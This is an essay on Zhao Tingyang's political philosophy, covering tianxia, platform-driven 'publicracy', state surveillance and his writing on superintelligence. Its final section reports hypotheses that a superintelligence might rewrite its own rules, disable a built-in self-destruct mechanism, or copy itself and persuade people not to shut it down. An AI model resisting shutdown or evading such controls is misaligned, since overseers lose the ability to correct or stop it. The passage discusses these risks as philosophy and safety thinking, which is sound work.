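# Zhao Tingyang on technological systems, political power and control of human life

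## Zhao Tingyang and the ideas behind his writing on technology

Zhao Tingyang (born 1961) is a Chinese political philosopher and a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. His best-known work draws on tianxia, an ancient Chinese term meaning "all under heaven", to propose a world system above existing states that excludes no people or country. He also writes about artificial intelligence, internet platforms and data, and argues that financial capital and networked technology have merged into a new kind of political power, which he calls global systemic power. It rules mostly by providing services that people do not want to refuse. Elections can continue as before while this power manufactures the opinions on which people vote. Zhao coined the word publicracy (daizhu, 代主) for this condition.

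Zhao links world order to digital technology by arguing that technology now works across the whole world, while the political institutions that might restrain it stop at national borders. He was already known for tianxia when the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank with a research centre at Peking University, took him on as a fellow for 2018–19. The institute's short profile, *Zhao Tingyang*, presents him only as a theorist of world order. His later collection of essays on AI includes a chapter answering the institute's questions about it.

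### Tianxia and its principles

The word tianxia appears on bronzes of the Zhou dynasty and in the earliest Chinese classics. Later dynasties often used it for their own empire, and English translators have followed them. Zhao uses the older, wider sense. In *All under Heaven*, a review of Zhao's book of the same title, the historian Peter Zarrow (2025) explains that Zhao takes tianxia to mean the world, as opposed to guo, a state. According to Zhao, the Zhou were too weak to control their many neighbours by force, so they offered them an alliance of many small, self-governing states under one Son of Heaven, with enough shared benefit to keep them in it. Zhao admits that this was more an ideal than a description, and that the system spent the last five of its eight centuries in decline before the Qin unification ended it in 221 BCE. He draws on it to argue that political thinkers should start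 with the world and ask what rules it would set for states, rather than start with states and ask what rules they might agree on, as modern theorists do.

Zhao thinks the modern approach has failed by its own standards. He argues that Immanuel Kant's plan for perpetual peace needed states with similar cultures and religions, so it cannot deal with the clash of civilisations that the political scientist Samuel Huntington described. The United Nations doesn't help much either, since its members are sovereign states with national interests to protect.

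Zhao summarizes the alternative in his half of *Tianxia*, an exchange with the French philosopher Régis Debray that dates from the coronavirus outbreak. A new tianxia would be based on three principles: a world with no outside, relational rationality and Confucian improvement.

"No outside" (wuwai, 无外) means that every nation belongs to one interdependent system, so none can treat another as external to it. Zhao draws here on Leibniz's idea that two things may each be possible but are "compossible" only if they can exist in the same world. Zhao wants an order in which all nations, with their different religions and ways of life, are compossible. Under the Zhou, a minister who lost his post in one vassal state could take a post in another without anyone thinking that he had gone abroad. Zhao would let present-day states keep their national sovereignty, but a "world sovereignty" would limit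 it on questions that affect all of humanity. The principle therefore allows borders and a great deal of local difference, but it does not allow nations to disregard the losses of people outside their borders.

Under Zhao's relational rationality, each party should first reduce mutual hostility and only then pursue its own exclusive gain. In the usual model of individual rationality, each party chooses whatever brings it the most. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can choose between a policy worth 12 to its own country that will make an enemy of its neighbour, and a policy worth 9 that will not. A government following Zhao's rule would choose the second policy, although individual rationality favours the first.

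One could object that this is only self-interest, calculated more carefully. If the neighbour's retaliation will cost 5, the first policy is worth 7, and a selfish government would also choose the second. Zhao partly accepts this. He thinks relational reasoning works better in the long run, because in a world with no outside an enemy cannot be sent away and the conflict returns. But his rule puts the reduction of hostility first even when the neighbour is too weak to retaliate, and in that case a selfish government would choose the first policy and gain the full 12. So the rule needs some support beyond prudence, at least where power is very unequal.

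### Confucian improvement and Pareto improvement

Zhao takes his third principle from a saying of Confucius, which he reads as meaning that a person gains if and only if he lets others gain too. He contrasts it with the Pareto improvement, a common standard in economics, in which someone gains and nobody loses. In a Confucian improvement, each party gains if and only if every other party gains.

Two neighbours, Anna and Bo, each earn 10. A new pump could raise their joint income by 5, with several possible outcomes. The last row of the table shows a different change, in which Anna gains at Bo's expense.

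| Outcome | Anna | Bo | Pareto improvement | Confucian improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps the whole gain | 15 | 10 | Yes | No |
| They share it | 13 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Bo gets a token share | 14.9 | 10.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anna gains and Bo loses | 18 | 9 | No | No |

The two standards disagree only about the first row. That change passes Pareto's test because Bo is no worse off, but fails Zhao's because Bo gains nothing. If a and b are the changes in Anna's and Bo's incomes, a Pareto improvement needs a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, with at least one above zero. A Confucian improvement needs a > 0 and b > 0.

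Economists call a change that leaves everybody better off a strict Pareto improvement. Zhao's idea would be the same if it applied only to single outcomes, but his "if and only if" applies to institutions. He wants rules under which Anna cannot get to 15 while Bo stays at 10. The difference shows when changes repeat. If Anna keeps the whole gain from four such pumps, one after another, she has 30 while Bo still has 10. Each step is a Pareto improvement because Anna gains and Bo loses nothing, but Zhao's rule would require Bo to gain each time as well.

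Bo might not gain much, though. If the token share in the third row is repeated four times, Anna ends with 29.6 and Bo with 10.4, and Zhao's condition holds throughout. The principle, as Zhao defines it, guarantees that everyone gains but doesn't set the size of each share. It would also forbid a change that hurts nobody if the gain from the pump could not be divided. Two neighbours can usually solve this with a side payment, but among two hundred countries, one that gained nothing would be enough to disqualify a change.

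Zhao's own example is the pandemic, where no one is safe unless everyone is. The example fits his argument because contagion itself links each person's safety to everyone else's. Most gains are not linked in this way. A company can profit from a new technology while its customers, or workers in another country, get nothing. In such cases institutions have to create the link, as Zhao acknowledges when he says the Confucian standard requires arrangements that let everyone improve at the same time.

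### World-scale technology, national politics

Modern politics, as Zhao describes it, has two basic units, the individual and the nation-state, and each pursues its own exclusive interest. Neither matches the scale of the systems that now connect people. In the tianxia book, he treats globalisation and rapid technical change as forces that are breaking up this order. Zarrow reports a hopeful version of the argument, in which information networks spread knowledge that rich states used to monopolise. This shrinks those states' advantage and makes zero-sum competition between countries less and less sensible. Technology would thus prepare the ground for tianxia.

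In a darker version, the same technologies support greater despotism than any earlier ruler could achieve. Zarrow notes that Zhao, despite his hopes, gives more space to how globalisation and technology could produce a world autocracy. Both versions share the premise about scale but differ over who ends up controlling the networks, which the premise does not determine.

Zhao applied the premise to artificial intelligence in a 2022 Chinese book whose title means "the myth or elegy of artificial intelligence". *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review by Xuejian Zhou, notes that the book's second chapter moves from safety conditions, including self-destruct mechanisms for superintelligence, to world politics. Zhao argues that controlling capital and power requires a new form of politics, and that only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks.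 The most obvious use of such a system would be as a global authority with the power to limit high-risk behaviour anywhere.

A theorist of world order would find AI a convenient case because a state that bans a dangerous line of research binds only the people under its own laws. Researchers elsewhere can carry on, and the state that stopped has to worry about what they will build. Each government then has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. This supports the claim that national law alone is not enough. Zhao makes a stronger claim by writing "only", since states also have treaties, joint inspections and common technical standards, which reach across borders without any sovereignty above them. He distrusts these because they start from national interests, and his conclusion depends on that distrust as much as on the facts about technology.

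### The texts and their dates

Zhao's first major book on tianxia came out in Chinese in 2005. He makes his argument about technology in a later book, which came out in 2016. The University of California Press published Joseph Harroff's English translation, *All under Heaven*, in 2021. The book is a work of political philosophy and Chinese history, and technology comes up mainly towards the end, where Zhao discusses the conditions for a new tianxia. In an appendix to the English edition, he sketches "smart democracy", a voting system in which expert committees can block a popular choice. He set out the same proposal separately in a May 2021 essay, "A Feasible Smart Democracy".

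Zhao's 2018 essay on near-term and long-term worries about AI touches on both of his interests, since it covers the technology's present effects and the prospect of superintelligence. He developed the political side in a debate in Berlin in November 2019 and again in an August 2023 interview.

Zhao's 2022 book on AI is mainly about superintelligence, by which he means a machine that exceeds general human ability and is conscious of itself. Zhou describes the book as being about whether a machine could reflect on and rewrite its own rules, and what would be left of human existence if it did. Zhao sees more danger in that possible self-consciousness than in anything current systems can do. The passage on tianxia is comparatively short. Zhao discusses platforms, finance and democracy more fully in the tianxia book and the essay on smart democracy.

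The same goes for the English edition of the AI essays, Zhao's *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities* (2027), from Routledge. The title refers to a future in which humans and machines are both subjects, beings with a will and a point of view. The 178-page book has six chapters from before ChatGPT and three from after it. The essay on near-term and long-term worries is the second chapter. Several chapter titles mention self-consciousness or the theory of knowledge. The copyright year is 2027, but booksellers were taking advance orders with a planned release date of 17 September 2026. Their listings do not establish that the book has appeared.

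In 2026 the Commercial Press published Zhao's revision of the 2022 book in Chinese, under a title that means "when AI thinks independently". The newspaper Guangming Daily interviewed him about it. 新浪财经's *光明日报专访赵汀阳* (2026) previewed the interview on 23 September, and the Chinese army's news site, 中国軍网, reprinted it on 10 October as *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* ("In the future, can AI become a subject and truly surpass humans?").

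Most of the conversation is about minds. Zhao says he learned from large language models how far learning from experience can go with enough data and speed, and that philosophers had underestimated it. He still thinks that AI cannot reflect on its own thinking, and for him the "singularity" would be the moment when it can. He doubts that machines would then exterminate humanity, because they would lose their richest source of material, but he fears that people would survive with no future of their own to make. He would therefore develop only specialised AI, for tasks such as mathematics or engineering, and leave decisions to humans.

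In June 2026, Zhao wrote in an endorsement of Yang Qingfeng's book *Artificial Superintelligence*, posted on a Fudan University page, that every strategy for responding to superintelligence has shortcomings and may fail.

In the Guangming Daily interview, reprinted on 中国军网, Zhao makes a political argument that does not depend on machines being conscious. He says that technology began as a tool people used, but once it becomes a system that governs life, people become its users. The final danger, in his view, is that they end up supplying its resources.

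## How services that people welcome become political power

Zhao's May 2021 essay *A Feasible Smart Democracy* contains his fullest account of how a tool people use can become a system that governs them. It centres on global systemic power, in which Zhao includes finance, internet platforms, AI, big data and new media. He thinks this power began as economic power and became political while still looking like commerce. He argues step by step and offers no measurements, so some steps are much stronger than others.

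### From convenience to dependence

Modern societies became efficient by dividing life into separate functions. Gyms sold exercise, newspapers carried politics and churches taught values. According to Zhao, digital platforms have recombined these functions, so that one thing now serves several at once, which he calls "superposition". His examples include hairstyles, interior decoration, gyms and wilderness landscapes. When an algorithm promotes one of these as part of a lifestyle, it also spreads the political, religious or moral attitudes that go with it.

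Suppose a young couple watches home-decoration videos every evening for months, and the videos show detached houses with large gardens and two cars in the drive. Nobody in the videos mentions politics, but the couple still picks up a view of how a family should live. That view will matter when their town votes on whether to build a tram line or widen the road.

A political leaflet would have put the couple on their guard, because they would know that somebody wanted their vote. The algorithm picks videos using data about what people already like, so each one feels to the couple like something they wanted to see. Zhao thinks this makes promotion disguised as service far more successful than political propaganda, religious preaching or traditional advertising. He writes that the main tools of power in early civilisations were military force and knowledge, but now "service is power, and the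 best service generates the most power".

As the services improve and cover more of life, people come to depend on them psychologically and socially as well as economically. They also begin to take ready-made opinions from the services, because this is easier than thinking a question through. Zhao argues that when people say what they think, an algorithm has usually chosen the underlying value for them. He exempts the minority with what he calls Kantian autonomy, who reason for themselves about both intellectual and moral questions.

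The couple can still watch something else, buy a flat and vote for the tram, but Zhao thinks they have lost the independent judgement they would have used to choose. He writes, harshly, that total service "collectively makes people stupid". A power that can shape what people want has little need to forbid anything, so it can rule without visible force.

Zhao's argument that people come to take their opinions from the services they depend on is weaker than he suggests. A farmer depends on the electricity company but takes no opinions from it. Dependence gives a service power over people's opinions only when the service also selects what they read and watch, as search engines and social feeds do. A payment app has much less of this power unless it is bundled with a feed.

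People also borrowed opinions from parents, priests and newspapers long before algorithms. Zhao concedes that the fully autonomous self is an assumption of modern philosophy that doesn't realistically describe anyone. So the couple never had wholly independent views to lose. Zhao would need to show that the feed leaves them less able to question their views than a village or a newspaper would have, and he doesn't make that comparison. One difference in his favour is that a whole village heard the same sermon and could argue about it afterwards, while a feed adjusts to each viewer, who may not know what the neighbours have seen.

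### The Berlin warning

Zhao had voiced the same fear before the 2021 essay, at a discussion of the German edition of his tianxia book at the Free University of Berlin on 4 November 2019. Zhao, Feger and colleagues published the exchanges in Chinese (*Berlin debates*). Zhao told the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser that the internet had not become the free and democratic virtual society people once expected. He said it had repeated and even magnified prejudice, rumour and hatred, and left people's privacy and freedom open to violation at any moment. He expected great benefits from AI, quantum computers and gene editing, but said he also heard the footsteps of a new despotism that would rule through technology.

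Neuhäuser had just remarked that the book criticises the rise of technological power in many places. Zarrow also found in it the prospect of a higher level of despotism, so the worry dates back at least to the Chinese edition of 2016. In Berlin, Zhao stressed harms that people resent, such as lies and intrusion. The essay puts more weight on services that people enjoy and are less likely to organise against. Zhao calls the result a "new authoritarianism". Both versions can be called technological autocracy, since the ruling power works through technology and has little use for soldiers or decrees.

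### Elections with manufactured opinions

Constitutions protect people mainly against governments. Laws limit what officials may do, separate institutions check each other, and voters can remove a leader at the next election. Zhao compares these safeguards to a firewall designed to block an old-fashioned tyrant. They don't block a recommendation system, because it doesn't hold office or arrest anyone.

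In the town with the tram vote, the platform shows lawful videos, residents vote freely and officials count the votes honestly, so a court would find nothing wrong. But if the videos produced the majority, and that majority voted against the common interest, Zhao would call the result publicracy. He also calls publicracy a Trojan horse, because it enters democracy through democracy's own rules.

Zhao thinks that democracy's most distinctive advantage, its low risk of violent revolution, makes this easier. An autocratic government claims full authority, so people hold it responsible for everything, and a disaster it can't handle may lead to a violent revolution. An elected government has only limited powers lent by the voters, who have to take responsibility themselves if they choose badly. This also suits any group that can steer the voters, because it can get the policy it wants while they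 take the blame. He likens such groups to shareholders who take most of the profit and leave the government with a manager's limited powers.

Zhao traces the weakness to ancient Athens, where the agora was both the public square and the market. Citizens were supposed to test opinions by argument in the square, whereas the most popular product wins in a market. Zhao thinks the square easily turns into a market of opinions because people are more drawn to fiction than to fact, and a bigger square gives rumours, jokes and lies a larger audience. Platforms such as Facebook, Twitter and WeChat are also both square and market. Zhao told the sociologist Sari Hanafi in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (2024) that if more people choose apples, then apples are more welcome, and that votes work the same way.

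His case is stronger than the comparison suggests, because a voter has less reason than a shopper to check what she hears. Someone who buys a bad apple finds out when she bites into it, and only she has wasted her money. A voter who chooses a bad transport policy may never learn what the other one would have done, and her neighbours have to live with the result too. She should therefore be easier to mislead than a shopper who has already bought one bad apple.

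A publicracy would be hard to recognise, though. Zhao defines manufactured opinion partly as opinion that departs from the common interest. Yet he also argues that voters can go wrong without being manipulated, because choices that make sense for each person can add up to a result that is bad for all. A skilful advertising campaign might also manufacture support for vaccination and benefit everyone. So the result alone doesn't prove whether the opinion behind it was manufactured.

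Zhao and colleagues record that, in Berlin, Zhao tried to distinguish what people need from what they want. He gave the example of a teacher whose students may not want to learn what is good for them. But somebody then has to know what voters need, and Zhao would give experts much of that job. Evidence of publicracy would have to be about how people came to hold their opinions, regardless of what one thinks of those opinions.

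His accounts also differ on what manufactured opinion looks like. The essay describes democracies tearing themselves apart as consensus disappears. In the interview with Hanafi, Zhao says that the powers behind publicracy remake the public's mind and create "one common mind". The two accounts may be compatible if people quarrel about candidates while sharing the same consumer habits of thought, and the essay does hold that capitalist groups profit no matter who opposes whom. But if both division and conformity count as signs of publicracy, it is hard to imagine a democracy without such signs.

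### Consent and the cost of leaving

Zhao argues that a service can dominate people even when they welcome it, because they "cannot refuse" a total service. Domination usually means imposing one's will on others, which doesn't seem to happen to someone who signs up for a service, enjoys it and can cancel next month. By "cannot refuse", Zhao could mean that the service is too attractive to turn down, or that people would lose too much by leaving.

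A service's appeal alone doesn't give its provider power over the people who use it. Difficulty in leaving is a more serious matter. If a hundred parents at a school all use the same messaging service, a parent who leaves alone loses touch with the other 99 and misses news such as a new date for the school trip. They would lose almost nothing if they all moved together. Each parent is free to leave but can't make the others follow, so they may all stay with a service that most of them dislike, and their continued use is then poor evidence of consent.

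Zhao (2022) argues in *If the Metaverse Becomes an Ontological Event* that moving to a virtual world would not free people from the problems of politics, capital and ideology, because those acting in it would still be people from this world.

Being able to leave a service easily matters less under a stricter idea of domination. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a master dominates his slave even if he is kind and never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. By this standard, the test is whether a platform can change what millions of people see without giving them any say in it, even if they are satisfied with the service.

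Zhao needs something like this standard because his own principle of Confucian improvement helps little here. The user gets entertainment and the company gets revenue, and if neither can gain without the other, the arrangement seems to satisfy the principle. The philosopher Stefan Gosepath raised a similar problem in Berlin, though not about platforms. He said a much stronger party can keep dominating others who submit for a small benefit, especially if an effective ideology makes the relationship look legitimate. According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhao entirely agreed about the danger. He replied that ethics exists only in societies where everyone is weak, and that humans are lucky to be weak. A power too large for anyone to challenge would end that luck, but this objection is about unequal power, which a rule that everyone must gain doesn't capture.

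Personal AI agents are a useful example because they act for people as well as showing them things. A woman might connect one to her email and bank card so that it can answer messages and do her shopping.

She has consented in a fairly strong sense, since she set up the agent herself and can switch to a competitor. But she agreed only to the general arrangement and may never look at the individual purchases. After a year she may no longer know what other shops charge. If the agent has also learned her contacts, her calendar and the way she writes, she will have to teach all of this to a new one if she switches. Each month of good service therefore makes it a little more inconvenient to cancel, though she still can.

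If many people signed up for such agents, that would show that people welcome them, which is the first half of Zhao's argument. To show that people depend on them, we would need to know how many users try to leave and what they lose by leaving.

### Disguised and open persuasion

Zhao's claim that disguised promotion works far better than propaganda should be easier to test, although he cites no test of it. Researchers could give one group a chatbot that covertly argues against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic comes up. With a second group, the chatbot would openly try to persuade them in a single conversation. If the simple version of Zhao's claim is right, the first group should change their minds more.

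It isn't obvious that it would. People may be on their guard against an open persuader, as the couple would be with a leaflet, but an open persuader can also make its whole case at once and answer objections. A covert one has to wait for the topic to come up, because users would get suspicious if it raised economic policy every day. Reasoning alone can't settle which of these effects is larger.

Even if the experiment clearly favored open argument, Zhao could reply that its chatbot argues against what people believe, whereas the algorithms he describes give people more of what they are ready to like. The couple with the decoration videos never heard an argument about trams. They acquired a taste, and their opinion on the tram later followed from it. An experiment on one economic policy wouldn't measure that kind of influence.

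A way of life also takes years to change, and even an experiment that ran for years could miss the change. Researchers compare people who receive a treatment with people who do not, but both groups live in the same society. If online feeds have changed what a whole generation regards as a normal home, the change will appear in both groups, and the comparison will show no difference. Researchers could instead compare towns where a service arrived in different years, but they would have to separate its effect from the other differences between the towns.

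Zhao could therefore be right about lifestyles, but he gives no evidence for his claim that this slower influence is "far more successful" than open propaganda. The burden of proof is on him, particularly because a claim about slow, unnoticed change is easy to make and hard to refute.

### Social movements

Hanafi also objected that if democracy were as thoroughly captured as Zhao suggests, it would be hard to explain why social movements still exist. Even with a Trojan horse inside it, Hanafi argued, democracy is not a closed system and can produce ecological, economic and political alternatives.

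Zhao agreed that democracy is not closed. He described social movements as "spontaneous democracy", though with support from some organisations, and said he respects them and does not consider them Trojan horses. But he cautioned that unreasonable passion can mislead a movement into asking for more than a state or the world can afford. He quoted an old saying that a housewife knows the expenses of running a family, and said he prefers a "cool democracy" to a hotter one. He then asked Hanafi how we can know which changes are better for a society.

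That is a fair question, but it doesn't answer Hanafi's objection. He asked how people under a publicracy could come up with alternatives at all, and Zhao replied that some alternatives are unwise. A movement can demand far too much and still consist of people who made up their own minds. Once Zhao grants that movements are spontaneous, he can no longer say without qualification, as he does in the 2021 essay, that public opinion is "nothing but algorithmic consciousness".

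Zhao might have pointed out that social movements now recruit on the same platforms, whose algorithms affect which protests people hear about. This would support a more modest claim, that platforms influence public opinion without producing all of it. That claim leaves room for social movements, and it would still matter politically because even a small shift in opinion can decide a close election.

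## Who controls the systems: companies, states or the machines

Influence over public opinion gives someone power only if they can choose the direction of that influence. Zhao's term "global systemic power" covers finance and technology together, which leaves unclear who makes that choice. When he does identify someone, it is usually the owners of capital or, in his writing on superintelligence, a future machine. He says much less about governments, although they buy and regulate many of the same systems.

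### Companies and the owners of capital

In the 2021 essay, Zhao blames capital. He thinks global systemic power has outgrown the state and religion, which used to restrain such power, and has given colonialism a new form. In his view, the groups behind this systemic power benefit no matter who wins an election.

Suppose two parties spend most of their advertising money on the same platform. Whichever party wins will need the platform again in four years, so the new government has a reason not to tax the company heavily or inspect its algorithm, even though the company supported neither side. If the company operates in a hundred countries, it can also warn each government that strict rules would lead it to invest in a neighbouring country instead.

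The argument works less well when companies want different things. A car maker and a tram builder can't both gain from the same transport policy, and a platform would gain if its main rival were broken up. Zhao writes about powerful groups as if they had a single interest. They may well share an interest in low taxes and loose rules on data, and could win every election on those questions, but on many others some of them must lose.

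Federico Cugurullo, a geographer in Dublin, also argues in *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a few powerful stakeholders decide undemocratically how AI is made and spread. His essay draws on Marx and appeared in Chinese translation in May 2026. He wants citizens to be able to steer the development of AI or prevent it from the start. Zhao shares his worry about concentrated power but has less faith in citizens, because he thinks most of their opinions already come from algorithms.

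At the Berlin discussion in 2019, Christian Neuhäuser said that Zhao's tianxia book criticises technological power but never discusses companies. He counted companies among the most powerful actors of the age and said that they make up more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economies. He also thought that no other kind of actor is so perfectly designed to pursue its own interest in competition with others, which is the behaviour Zhao wants relational rationality to restrain. Neuhäuser asked how anyone could establish tianxia against the resistance of companies, whether companies would exist in it at all, and, if not, who would organise large economic projects.

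Zhao and colleagues record that Zhao called this an especially important question and admitted, with some embarrassment, that he had not studied companies. He agreed with Neuhäuser's view of them. When discussing the future of capitalism, he said that elements of capitalism and socialism might both survive in a mixed civilisation, but he called this imagination, not prophecy.

The ranking of economies doesn't prove much about Zhao's kind of power, since an oil company can have higher sales than a social network without influencing what anybody believes. The objection is still serious, because Zhao's account of dependence would change if he looked at how companies earn their money. A platform that sells advertising needs people to keep watching, so it has a much stronger reason to take up their time than one that sells subscriptions, which may earn just as much from people who rarely log in,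 as long as they don't cancel.

Zhao's own plans also rely on companies. He told Neuhäuser that the material conditions for tianxia include the internet, AI, quantum technology, controlled nuclear fusion and perhaps a digital world currency. Companies develop much of this technology, and Zhao says that a future tianxia must belong to everyone without explaining how control of the technology would pass from companies to everyone.

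### The state and the silence on China

Zhao names WeChat alongside Facebook and Twitter as a tool of publicracy. But David Ownby, who translated the 2021 essay into English, notes that the essay mentions contemporary France and the United States and not contemporary China. Ownby finds it hard to tell whether Zhao thinks China is already democratic or is pinning his hopes on democracy elsewhere.

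Whatever the reason, the omission leaves part of the theory untested. Publicracy works through democratic procedures, so the word doesn't fit a country where voters cannot replace the government. The same services can make people dependent there too, but if the government can give the company orders, the company doesn't rule alone. Zhao assumes, when he compares constitutions to a firewall, that they already protect people against governments and fail only against the new danger.

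At a discussion in Berlin, Zhao told Luise Müller, a law professor, that he distrusts political authority because it carries the danger of dictatorship, and that he also distrusts democracy. He told Hans Feger, the chair, that the lack of a concept of individual autonomy had brought China many disasters. His principles would allow him to criticise a state that rules through technology.

China is also a good test of his claim that the new power largely escapes states. Since March 2022, major platforms there have had to register any recommendation system that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and update the entry when they change the system (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). The first published batch included filings from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Zhao wrote his essay ten months before the rule took effect. Registration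 doesn't prove that officials understand the algorithms, but the state's power to require it shows that it has not lost control of its platforms.

During the pandemic, a single service also gave the Chinese authorities direct power over people's movements. With the help of platforms such as Alibaba, they assigned people a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. In 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their deposits. The customers literally could not refuse this service, to use Zhao's phrase, and a government held the power behind it.

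### Facial recognition and the limits of prediction

*How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) reports on a study by the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues. They used news data to find 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and compared them with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after an incident, local authorities bought significantly more facial-recognition services and high-resolution cameras.

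It is harder to tell whether the cameras reduced protest, because police buy them where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make cameras appear to cause unrest. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, which police don't control and which can make protests more likely. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest in prefectures that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

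The economists also allowed for differences in wealth and concluded that the technology discourages protest, though they acknowledge that they cannot directly estimate its effect. A prefecture with many cameras may also have more police officers, in which case some of the effect attributed to the cameras would be due to the officers.

The companies also benefited. In the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract, a firm produced about 49 percent more software products than before. At least in this industry, the state gained a means of control from the firms and the firms gained business from the state, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao's picture of capital escaping from governments.

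But recognising a face is much easier than predicting who will rebel. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a 99 percent accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would probably find all ten. It would also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a threat. In general, the share of flagged people who are real threats is hp / (hp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of threats in the population, h is the share of threats the system catches and f is the share of innocent people it flags. When p is tiny, even a small f means that most of the people flagged are innocent.

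A government that sets a stricter threshold will miss some of the ten, but keeping the looser one will anger thousands of people who have done nothing. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI can't remove it.

Their arithmetic alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If f fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, the system would flag about one innocent person. A government could also use a second AI system to read the messages of the 10,000, which would once have taken a whole department months. Their other reasons are stronger because they concern incentives that better software doesn't remove. People who know that a system searches for certain words will choose different ones, and local officials who want to look competent will send their superiors misleading data.

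The dilemma also matters less for the technological autocracy Zhao describes, which could tolerate many more errors than predictive policing can. A platform that recommends the wrong video loses a few seconds of someone's attention, which is far less serious than making enemies of a whole family by arresting the wrong person. A government that shaped what people want would also not need to find the ten rebels, because it could try to ensure that few others wanted to join them.

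### Zheng Yongnian's sheepdog

In *Social order in age of artificial intelligence*, Zheng Yongnian (2025), a political scientist in Shenzhen, says that governments and large platforms control the systems together. He once argued that the internet empowered both the state and society, but he now thinks that AI empowers states, companies and individuals very unequally. Like Zhao, he fears that people who rely on these tools will think less for themselves, a condition he calls "artificial ignorance". He thinks the damage grows with use, so, contrary to the usual concern about new technologies, he worries more about people who have access than about those who lack it.

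He compares the emerging order to a shepherd, a sheepdog and a flock. AI can already do the sheepdog's work. Social media lets everyone in the flock speak, but most people follow influencers who profit from their anger. Zheng notes that twentieth-century novelists warned mainly about governments, whereas capital and influencers now also help keep people ignorant.

Zheng still wants the government to take the lead. He argues that companies exist to make private profits and that isolated users are too weak to supervise them, which leaves the government as the body with a public purpose. Citing Thomas Hobbes's argument that people need a strong sovereign to escape disorder, he suggests that the virtual world may also need a sovereign first and democracy later. He wants governments and platforms to use AI to monitor "irrational" speech, but warns governments not to regulate selectively.

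Zheng's case against leaving platforms to regulate themselves is convincing. It is less clear why his remedy wouldn't just give the government a better tool for controlling people. A government that monitors speech has to decide what counts as irrational, and it will be tempted to include criticism of itself. Zheng doesn't explain what would make it give up this power when the time came for democracy. He does ask whether AI could one day stop being a tool of those in power and rule people itself, which is the possibility that worries Zhao most.

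### Superintelligence as a ruler

In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, Ding summarises Zhao's 2018 essay, in which Zhao first discusses four near-term worries and then the long-term danger of superintelligence. The four worries are unemployment, estrangement between people, AI weapons, and a paradox about self-driving cars.

With cars, jobs and weapons, one can still look for a person who made the decision. A manufacturer programs the car, an employer replaces the staff and an army deploys the weapon. But people can become estranged without anyone deciding that they should. If neighbours accept advice, company and help with their tax forms from machines, they have fewer reasons to call on each other, and after ten years they may hardly know each other.

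Superintelligence would go further, because it could give orders with no human behind them. Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, already saw the danger as a self-conscious machine that could rewrite its own rules. A powerful traffic system may control every light in a city and still have the job of getting people where they want to go, but the machine Zhao fears could decide that this was no longer its job. Zhou adds that, in Zhao's later book, such a machine could change society's norms as well as its own program to suit itself.

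The best argument for taking the possibility of machine control seriously is that human rulers always need other people, while a machine might not. Companies need customers and staff, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Strikes, boycotts and elections could not constrain a machine that provided its own labour and energy.

Zhao's emphasis on self-consciousness is questionable. A system with no awareness of itself could rewrite its own software to help it finish a task, and the result might be just as hard to control.

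Cugurullo rejects runaway AI as a myth that treats machines as people. He thinks it distracts from the few who are really in control. That is a fair warning against letting companies blame their products. But a company can have full control over whether to release a system and still be unable to predict or control what the system does.

According to Ding, Zhao's first safety condition is boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and superintelligence would not compete for resources. This would remove one cause of conflict, but they might still compete for land, metals or control over decisions. The second condition is a kind of bomb inside the AI that destroys it if it tries to modify its programming. The trigger is an action, so engineers could build the bomb without first determining whether the machine is conscious. They would still have to distinguish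 forbidden changes from ordinary learning, which also changes a system, and a machine cleverer than its makers might disable the bomb first.

In a 2025 article, Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher whose book Zhao endorsed, suggests that a superintelligence facing shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people not to switch it off. Persuasion would be the hardest to guard against, since a bomb set off by changes to the program would not stop a machine from persuading people with a good argument.

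Zhao's third condition is tianxia, and Yang reports that Zhao regards the development of AI as ultimately a political problem. But Yang finds Zhao's broader description of AI as an "upgrade of existence", a technology that opens up new ways of living, inadequate for superintelligence. Yang calls it a "leap" instead, and thinks humans may have no choice but to trust such a machine unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Yang also hopes for a kind of contract between humans and machines, but people who trusted a machine unconditionally would have no means of enforcing one, which is a good reason to prefer Zhao's caution.

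### Whom to restrain

If companies hold the power, the usual remedy is competition law. Zheng points out that breaking up an internet company goes against the logic of an industry built on connections. The parents who all use one messaging service would not want a regulator to split them between two. He writes that since the Microsoft case, regulators have tended to make companies open up instead, and the companies have grown even larger. Requiring rival services to exchange messages would let one parent leave without losing touch with the rest, but it would not address feeds that select what people see.

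If the state holds the power, people need courts that the state obeys. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow's subway surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour, finding that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Russia no longer recognised the court by then, so the ruling offers little protection to protesters in Moscow, though it is still a precedent for the court's member states.

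Reducing one of these two dangers can increase the other. Companies stay in charge if the government is too weak to control their platforms, but a government with that power can learn to use the platforms itself, as the Henan officials did with the health codes. Any law against platform power therefore needs to limit what officials may do with the data and algorithms they inspect.

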